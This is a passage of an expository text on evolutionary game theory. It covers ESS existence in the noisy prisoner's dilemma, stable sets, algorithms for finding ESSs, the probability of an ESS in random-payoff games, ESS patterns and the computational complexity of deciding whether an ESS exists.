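Lorberbaum returned to the problem with colleagues in *Are there really no evolutionarily stable strategies in the iterated prisoner's dilemma?*, which suggests that the earlier results "may be a mathematical technicality" because they allow players to be unrealistically perfect. In this version, a player can never cooperate with a probability below e or above 1 − e. For small enough e, exactly three strategies that remember only the previous round are ESSs:

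- **Pavlov** usually cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round, and otherwise usually defects.
- **Grudge** usually cooperates only if both players cooperated in the previous round.
- **Always Defect** usually defects after every history.

Pavlov's stability also depends on the payoffs. With the payoffs used above and w = 0.9, a constant defector earns 4 and 2 in alternate rounds against Pavlov, for a total of 30.5. Two Pavlov players earn only 30 each, so Pavlov is not even an equilibrium. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints*, which calls the strategy Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, finds it stable only if the benefit of cooperation is large enough relative to its cost. It also finds that if players take turns instead of moving at the same time, no cooperative strategy that remembers only one round is an ESS, even with mistakes. Mistakes therefore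 restore an ESS in some versions of the game, but they do not determine whether cooperation will evolve, because Always Defect is stable under the same conditions as the cooperative strategies.

### Limit ESSs and stable sets

Selten used hypothetical mistakes to define a limit ESS. A theorist gives moves a small minimum probability, finds an ESS of the altered game, and lets these probabilities shrink to zero. A strategy that such ESSs approach is a limit ESS of the original game. Always Defect is a limit ESS of the two-round prisoner's dilemma. If opponents occasionally cooperate by mistake in the first round, a mutant that rewards them by cooperating in the second loses 1 each time, however rare the mistakes are.

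However, a limit ESS is guaranteed to be stable only in the altered game. If nobody makes mistakes, the mutant still ties and its frequency can still drift. The definition also requires only one suitable way of adding mistakes, so a strategy can qualify because of mistakes that real animals never make.

Another approach is to look for a stable group of strategies. In an evolutionarily stable set, every member is neutrally stable, and any mutant that ties with a member on both conditions also belongs to the set. Suppose that Hawks can attack from the left or the right and the side makes no difference. With V = 2 and C = 4, all strategies that attack half the time form such a set, however they divide their attacks between the two sides. Drift can change how often animals attack from each side, but selection keeps the overall frequency of attack at one half.

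Tit for Tat does not belong to any evolutionarily stable set. Such a set would also have to include Always Cooperate, which ties with Tit for Tat. But Always Cooperate is not an equilibrium, since Always Defect earns 40 against it while residents earn 30.

van Veelen (2012), in *Robustness against indirect invasions*, approached the same question by following neutral mutants. A strategy is robust if no chain of them ever gives a further mutant a selective advantage. This turns out to be the same as belonging to an evolutionarily stable set that contains no smaller one. The concept separates harmless ties, like the one between left and right attacks, from dangerous ones. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, though, García and van Veelen's result means that no equilibrium is robust if another round is likely enough.

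### Searching for an ESS by computer

Finding an ESS is harder when players have several moves or hidden information, because the number of pure strategies can grow exponentially with the size of the game. *Computing Evolutionarily Stable Strategies in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2025) presents an algorithm that avoids listing them all. It represents a strategy by the probability of each sequence of the player's own moves. The algorithm finds an equilibrium, then repeatedly looks for another as far as possible from those already found. For each equilibrium, it takes the mutants that tie with the residents and searches for the one that does best on the tie-breaking condition. If that mutant loses, the equilibrium is an ESS.

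Ganzfried tested it on a model of competing groups of cancer cells. Treatment is strong or weak with equal probability, and the cells cannot observe which. Each group gets a favourable signal with probability 0.8 under weak treatment and 0.2 under strong treatment. It then multiplies, becomes resistant or goes dormant. The algorithm found seven equilibria in 0.287 seconds. In all of them, cells multiply after a favourable signal, and they differ only after an unfavourable one:

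| Response to an unfavourable signal | ESS? |
|---|---|
| Always multiply | yes |
| Always become resistant | yes |
| Always go dormant | yes |
| Resistant or dormant, half the time each | no |
| Multiply 59.2%, resistant 20.4%, dormant 20.4% | no |
| Multiply 75.3%, resistant 24.7% | no |
| Multiply 75.3%, dormant 24.7% | no |

This game can have ESSs because chance produces both signals, so every part of a strategy affects behaviour. In the two-round prisoner's dilemma, no equilibrium would pass the same test. Ganzfried treats strategies as identical if they differ only after moves that the player itself never makes. But Always Defect and its neutral mutant differ in how they respond to an opponent's move, so they count as separate strategies. Such ties also produce infinitely many equilibria, and Ganzfried leaves better ways of handling these cases to future work.

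The test is numerical, so it can also miss a real ESS. It ignores mutants within a distance of 0.01 of the residents and requires residents to win the tie-break by more than 0.00001. In the Hawk–Dove game, the residents' margin against the closest mutants it checks is 0.000025C. The algorithm would therefore reject the mixed ESS if C were 0.4 or less, although multiplying all the payoffs by ten would solve the problem. The median running time on a laptop was 21 seconds for the largest games Ganzfried tried, which had five signals and six actions, but a few slow cases raised the average to 165 seconds.

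## Games with random payoffs: how often an ESS is missing

Haigh's three-action game has no ESS. One way to find out how common games without an ESS are is to fill a payoff table with random numbers and calculate the probability that the resulting game has one. Suppose a game has n actions and its n² payoffs are independent draws from the same continuous distribution. Exact ties between payoffs then have probability zero.

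### Pure ESSs

Without ties, an action is a pure ESS exactly when it earns more against itself than any other action does, so its payoff against itself must be the highest in its column of the table. Each of the n payoffs in a column is equally likely to be the highest, so an action passes with probability 1/n. The columns are independent, so all n actions fail with probability (1 − 1/n)^n. The chance of at least one pure ESS is therefore

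1 − (1 − 1/n)^n

| Number of actions | Chance of a pure ESS |
|---|---|
| 2 | 75% |
| 3 | 70.4% |
| 5 | 67.2% |
| 10 | 65.1% |
| very many | 63.2% |

The average number of pure ESSs is exactly one for games of every size. The distribution of the payoffs doesn't affect this average, because only their order within each column matters. With two actions, the 25 per cent of games without a pure ESS all have a mixed ESS, by Haigh's theorem.

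With three actions, nearly 30 per cent of games have no pure ESS, but few of these have the cycle of rock–paper–scissors. For a cycle in a given direction, the three payoffs in each column must be in one particular order out of six, which has probability (1/6)³. There are two directions, so the cycle appears in 1 game in 108. *Evolutionary dynamics with random payoff matrices* (Duong and Han, 2024) describes a study of random payoffs that reached a similar conclusion and used it to explain why such cycles are rare in nature.

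### Mixtures of two actions

Hart, Rinott and Weiss (2008), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies of random games, and the vertices of random polygons*, turned the search for two-action ESSs into a geometry problem. To test a mixture of actions 1 and 2, they plot every action in the game as a point, with its payoff against action 1 on the horizontal axis and its payoff against action 2 on the vertical axis. Against an opponent that mixes the two, an action earns a weighted average of its coordinates. The best replies are therefore the first points touched by a downward-sloping line moving in from the upper right, where the opponent's mixture determines the line's slope.

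For a mixture of actions 1 and 2 to be an equilibrium, both of their points must lie on such a line, with no other point above it. The segment between them is then an upper-right edge of the shape made by stretching a rubber band around all the points. The quadratic test also requires each action to do worse against itself than the other action does against it, so action 1 must be at the upper-left end of the edge and action 2 at the lower-right end.

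With random payoffs, the two actions are the right way round half the time, so the average number of two-action ESSs in a game, counting every pair of actions, is half the average number of upper-right edges in one such picture. There is at least one such edge unless the same point is both the highest and the farthest right, which has probability 1/n. In a large game, the average number of two-action ESSs is therefore at least about one half, whatever the payoff distribution.

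If the distribution is symmetric, as the uniform and normal distributions are, the edges face all four diagonal directions equally often, so the average number of two-action ESSs is one eighth of the average number of edges. With three actions, the points always form a triangle, so the average is 3/8.

### When a few payoffs dwarf the rest

In larger games, the number of edges depends on how often very large payoffs occur. Hart and colleagues distinguish two classes of distribution. In the light-tailed class, which includes the uniform, normal and exponential distributions, the chance of a very large payoff falls at least exponentially with its size. The average number of edges then grows without limit as actions are added, and the chance of a two-action ESS tends to 1.

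In the heavy-tailed class, which includes the lognormal, Pareto and Cauchy distributions, that chance falls more slowly. The largest payoff in a column is usually far larger than the others. The point farthest to the right has an ordinary height, and the highest point is not unusually far to the right. A line joining them passes well above the rest, so the upper-right side almost always has a single edge. The average number of two-action ESSs tends to 1/2. Their number approaches a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for counts of rare and nearly independent events, so the chance of at least one tends to 1 − 1/√e, about 39 per cent.

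The boundary between the two classes can be sharp. If a payoff exceeds x with probability e^(−x^α), a large game almost certainly has a two-action ESS when α is 1 or more, but has only a 39 per cent chance of having one when α is even slightly below 1.

For very large games, the chances are:

| Kind of ESS | Light-tailed payoffs | Heavy-tailed payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Pure | 63% | 63% |
| Mixture of two actions | 100% | 39% |
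| Either of these | 100% | 78% |
| Any ESS | 100% | 84% (conjectured) |

The averages, 1 and 1/2, add up to 3/2, and 1 − e^(−3/2) is about 78 per cent. Hart and colleagues conjecture that mixtures of three actions add another 1/3 on average and that larger mixtures add almost nothing. If so, about 16 per cent of very large games with heavy-tailed payoffs have no ESS.

Even when payoffs have light-tailed distributions, an ESS may be nearly certain only in games with a huge number of actions. Hart and colleagues drew 10,000 points with uniform coordinates and found that their convex hull had 29 corners. If that number is typical, games with 10,000 actions have about 3.6 two-action ESSs on average, and roughly 3 per cent of them have none. With exponential payoffs, the average grows only as fast as log log n, where n is the number of actions.

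ESSs that mix many actions are rare. Duong and Han report that when payoffs are drawn from a uniform or normal distribution, almost all ESSs in a large game use a vanishingly small share of the actions. Part of the reason is the quadratic test, which requires that for any two actions in a mixed ESS, the two payoffs for meeting the same action add up to less than the two payoffs for meeting the other action. A random pair passes with probability one half. Ten actions can be split into five pairs, so a mixture of all ten can be an ESS in at most 1 game in 32.

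These figures are a poor guide to particular contests because the rules of a contest link its payoffs. In the contest of size, for example, two opponents' payoffs always add up to the prize minus both costs. This link leaves the contest without an ESS, and payoffs drawn independently at random would never have such a link. Duong and Han list correlated payoffs as an open problem.

### Which ESSs can exist together

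A game can have several ESSs, but by the Bishop–Cannings theorem, if p is an ESS, no other strategy that uses only p's actions can be one. The same proof rules out every other strategy that uses only best replies to p, because such a strategy also earns the same payoff against p as p does.

A strategy's support is the set of actions it uses. By the theorem, the support of one ESS can never contain the support of another. For instance, if a mixture of Hawk and Dove is an ESS, neither pure Hawk nor pure Dove can be one. It follows from Sperner's theorem, a standard result about sets, that a game with ten actions can have at most 252 ESSs.

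Chris Cannings and G. T. Vickers began studying these combinations systematically in 1988. Bishop, Broom and Southwell (2019), in *Chris Cannings*, credit him with much of the resulting theory. A pattern is a list of supports, and it is attainable if some payoff table has ESSs with exactly those supports.

Not every pattern that the theorem allows is attainable. With three actions, it allows nine kinds of pattern, including the empty one, if we ignore which action is which. Eight of them are attainable. The exception has an ESS on each of the three pairs. To see why it is impossible, subtract a constant from each column so that every action earns 0 against itself, which changes no comparison between strategies. Let a_ij be the payoff to action i against action j. If every pair has an ESS, all the payoffs between different actions must be positive. At the ESS of actions 1 and 2, action 3 cannot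 earn more than they do, which requires

a₃₁/a₂₁ + a₃₂/a₁₂ ≤ 1

Both terms are positive, so a₃₁ must be smaller than a₂₁. But at the ESS of actions 1 and 3, action 2 cannot earn more than they do, so by the same reasoning a₂₁ must be smaller than a₃₁.

The contradiction also applies to any three actions in a larger game. Ten actions form 45 pairs, for example, but at most 25 of these pairs can have an ESS in the same game, because ten points can be joined by at most 25 links without forming a triangle.

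Much of the work on patterns relied on a conjecture that if a pattern is attainable, so is any part of it. If it is true, mathematicians need to list only the largest attainable patterns. The conjecture was still open in 1996, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics. Broom, in *Patterns of evolutionarily stable strategies*, later proved it for a somewhat looser definition of "attainable". Broom, Cannings and Vickers, in *ESS Patterns*, started with a game that has an ESS using all its actions, then added new actions. They studied which two-action ESSs, each combining a new action with an old one, can exist alongside the original.

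### Regions of games without a fully mixed ESS

Games with no ESS fill whole regions of the space of possible payoffs. Haigh's game, for example, still has none if each of its nine payoffs changes by less than 0.5. The comparisons that rule out its pure strategies and its mixtures of two actions all have margins of at least 1, so such changes cannot reverse them. The mixture of all three actions also still fails the quadratic test. Actions 2 and 3 earn 3 each against themselves, a total of 6, and 0 and 4 against each other, a total of 4. Four changes of less than 0.5 cannot close the gap of 2. Hart and colleagues cite a version of rock–paper–scissors that also still has no ESS after small changes to its payoffs.

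Çelik, Isoldi and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Coexistence in Ecologies and Games*, found many regions where a weaker property holds: no ESS uses every action. They started from ecology, where the Lotka–Volterra equations are a standard model of how n species affect each other's growth. These equations are equivalent to the replicator equation for n + 1 actions. One action is the baseline, and the abundance of each species corresponds to how common another action is relative to that baseline. A species' growth rate when alone is its action's payoff against the baseline minus the baseline's payoff against itself. The effects of species on each other are also differences between payoffs.

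The signs show which species can grow alone and which species help or harm which others. Some combinations of signs, called "impossible ecologies", mean that the species can never coexist stably, whatever the strengths of these effects. A fully mixed ESS would attract nearby populations and so allow stable coexistence, so no game with these signs can have one. Small changes in payoffs leave the signs unchanged, so each impossible ecology rules out a fully mixed ESS throughout a region of games.

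Earlier researchers had identified eleven four-species ecologies that might be impossible and proved that three of them were. Çelik and colleagues proved that all eleven were impossible, along with infinite families of ecologies with more species. They also showed that the restriction applies only when all interactions are between pairs. For any growth rates and pairwise effects, they could add interactions among three and four individuals that made stable coexistence possible.

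The games in these regions may still have an ESS. In one impossible ecology, every species helps all the others but dies out when alone. In the corresponding game, every other action earns less against the baseline than the baseline does against itself, so the baseline is a strict equilibrium and therefore an ESS. The Bishop–Cannings theorem then rules out a fully mixed ESS.

Çelik and colleagues also give an example with five actions and no pure ESS. Its only fully mixed equilibrium plays all five equally often and is not an ESS. But the game has an ESS that plays actions 3 and 4 half the time each. Both earn 6 against this mixture, while no other action earns more than 5.5. The mixture also passes the quadratic test, because actions 3 and 4 earn a total of 7 when each plays against itself and 17 when they play against each other.

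### How hard it is to decide whether an ESS exists

A computer can look for an ESS by trying every support, but a game with n actions has 2ⁿ − 1 supports, which is 1,023 for ten actions and more than a million for twenty. Computer scientists have asked whether a much faster method could work for every game.

Computer scientists compare the difficulty of problems by sorting them into classes. A problem belongs to NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete. Nobody has found a fast method for solving them or proved that none exists. Deciding whether a two-player game has an equilibrium that gives one player at least a certain payoff is NP-complete. A computer can easily check a proposed equilibrium by confirming that neither player could do better by switching actions.

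An ESS is harder to check, because every possible mutant must lose, including those that tie with the residents at first. To decide whether a game has an ESS, we must determine whether there is a strategy that resists every mutant. Problems that combine "there is" and "for every" in this way belong to the second level of what computer scientists call the polynomial hierarchy.

Conitzer (2018), in *The Exact Computational Complexity of Evolutionarily Stable Strategies*, describes how researchers determined the problem's difficulty. Kousha Etessami and Andreas Lochbihler proved that the problem lies within the second level and is at least as hard as every problem in NP and in coNP, the class in which "no" answers have short proofs. Noam Nisan raised this lower bound in 2006. Conitzer then proved that the problem is complete for the second level, meaning that it is as hard as any problem there.

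Conitzer's proof turns mutants into groups of acquaintances. Suppose residents earn c against each other and against certain mutants. Each of these mutants' actions represents a person. It earns 0 against itself and against strangers, and c × k/(k − 1) against acquaintances. A mutant that mixes evenly over m people who all know each other therefore earns

c × (m − 1)/m × k/(k − 1)

against itself. This is at least c exactly when m is at least k. Such mutants also tie with the residents on the first-order condition, so the resident strategy is an ESS only if no k of these people all know each other. Deciding whether such a group exists is a well-known NP-complete problem.

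In Conitzer's game, different resident strategies correspond to different guest lists, and the game has an ESS exactly when some guest list contains no group of k mutual acquaintances. Conitzer duplicated the remaining actions to rule out any other ESS because, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a strategy cannot be an ESS if a mutant can replace part of it with something that behaves identically. A second version of the proof avoids exact duplicates by replacing each of those actions with three that form a rock–paper–scissors game.

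This construction is hard because of actions that residents never use but that would earn them the same payoff as the actions they do use. Random payoffs almost never produce such ties, so the quadratic test only has to cover the actions that residents use, and a computer can run it quickly. An ESS without these ties is called regular. Etessami and Lochbihler proved that deciding whether a game has a regular ESS is NP-complete, which is still hard but one level lower in the polynomial hierarchy than the general problem.

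Restricting the payoffs in other ways may not make an ESS easier to recognise. *On the computational complexity of evolution* (Avramopoulos, 2015) shows that even when both players always receive the same payoff, deciding whether a given strategy is an ESS is as hard as any problem in coNP. In these games, an ESS is the same as an equilibrium that attracts nearby populations under the replicator equation, so recognising such equilibria is equally hard.

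Conitzer finds it ironic that an ESS is harder to compute than an equilibrium, since the concept comes from evolution and is often used to explain how a simple process might reach an equilibrium. But the result concerns the hardest games of each size. Conitzer acknowledges that the games researchers actually study may have extra structure that makes an ESS easy to find. In the waiting contest, for example, a short calculation is enough to find the ESS and prove that it is the only one.

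### Games with three or more players

When more than two players meet, an ESS has to pass more comparisons. With three players, residents and mutants are first compared against two residents. If they tie, they are compared against one resident and one mutant, and if they tie again, against two mutants.

The Bishop–Cannings theorem no longer holds. Ganzfried (2025), in *Computing Evolutionarily Stable Strategies in Multiplayer Games*, gives a three-player game with two actions, A and B. If opponents play A with probability x, A earns more than B by

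−2(2x − 1)(3x − 1)

This is positive only when x is between 1/3 and 1/2. Playing A half the time is an ESS, because A earns less than B when opponents play A more often and more than B when they play it slightly less often. Always playing B is also an ESS, even though its support lies inside that of the mixture. With two players, the payoff difference between two actions is linear in x and can change sign only once. Each additional player allows another change of sign. A four-player game can therefore have two mixed ESSs, and *Evolutionary and asymptotic stability in symmetric multi-player games* gives an example in which they play the first action with probabilities 1/4 and 3/4.

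Deciding whether an ESS exists also becomes a different kind of problem, because equilibria are now solutions of polynomial equations. Blanc and Hansen (2022), in *Computational Complexity of Multi-Player Evolutionarily Stable Strategies*, connect this problem to a version of the polynomial hierarchy that uses real numbers. Even checking whether a given strategy is an ESS is as hard as deciding whether a set of polynomial conditions holds for all real numbers.

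Ganzfried's algorithm nevertheless solves small games quickly. It goes through the supports from smallest to largest and looks for an equilibrium on each. Since one support can have several equilibria, it keeps searching for another as far as possible from those already found, as Ganzfried's algorithm for games with hidden information does. It accepts strict equilibria immediately. It first tests the others against pure mutants, which is quick, and then searches for a mixed mutant that could invade.

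Ganzfried used a laptop to test the algorithm on 600 random three-player games, 100 for each number of actions from three to eight. The payoffs were drawn uniformly between −1 and 1.

| Actions | Games with no ESS | ESSs per game | Average time for full search | Average time to first ESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1.68 | 0.05 s | 0.01 s |
| 4 | 2 | 1.83 | 0.16 s | 0.02 s |
| 5 | 5 | 2.18 | 0.54 s | 0.05 s |
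| 6 | 2 | 2.27 | 2.45 s | 0.10 s |
| 7 | 4 | 2.44 | 6.41 s | 0.70 s |
| 8 | 4 | 2.58 | 15.14 s | 0.67 s |

Only 20 of the 600 games had no ESS, too few to show whether the rate depends on the number of actions. The averages in the last column include the full searches of games with no ESS, which raises them considerably. In half the games with eight actions, the algorithm found an ESS within about 0.006 seconds, because most ESSs use only one or two actions and it tries those supports first.

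The number of pure ESSs agrees with the theory. For an action to be a pure ESS, its payoff when everyone plays it must be the highest of n random payoffs, which has probability 1/n. With n actions, the average should again be one pure ESS per game, and the 600 games had 596. Most other equilibria were unstable. Of the 1,482 equilibria in the games with eight actions, only 258 were ESSs, and testing against pure mutants alone ruled out 1,167 of the other 1,224.

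Like the algorithm for hidden information, this one ignores mutants very close to the residents. It can also miss an equilibrium that uses some action less than once in 10,000 plays. Each added action roughly doubles the number of supports it has to search, so although it is fast with eight actions, it would be much slower in much larger games.
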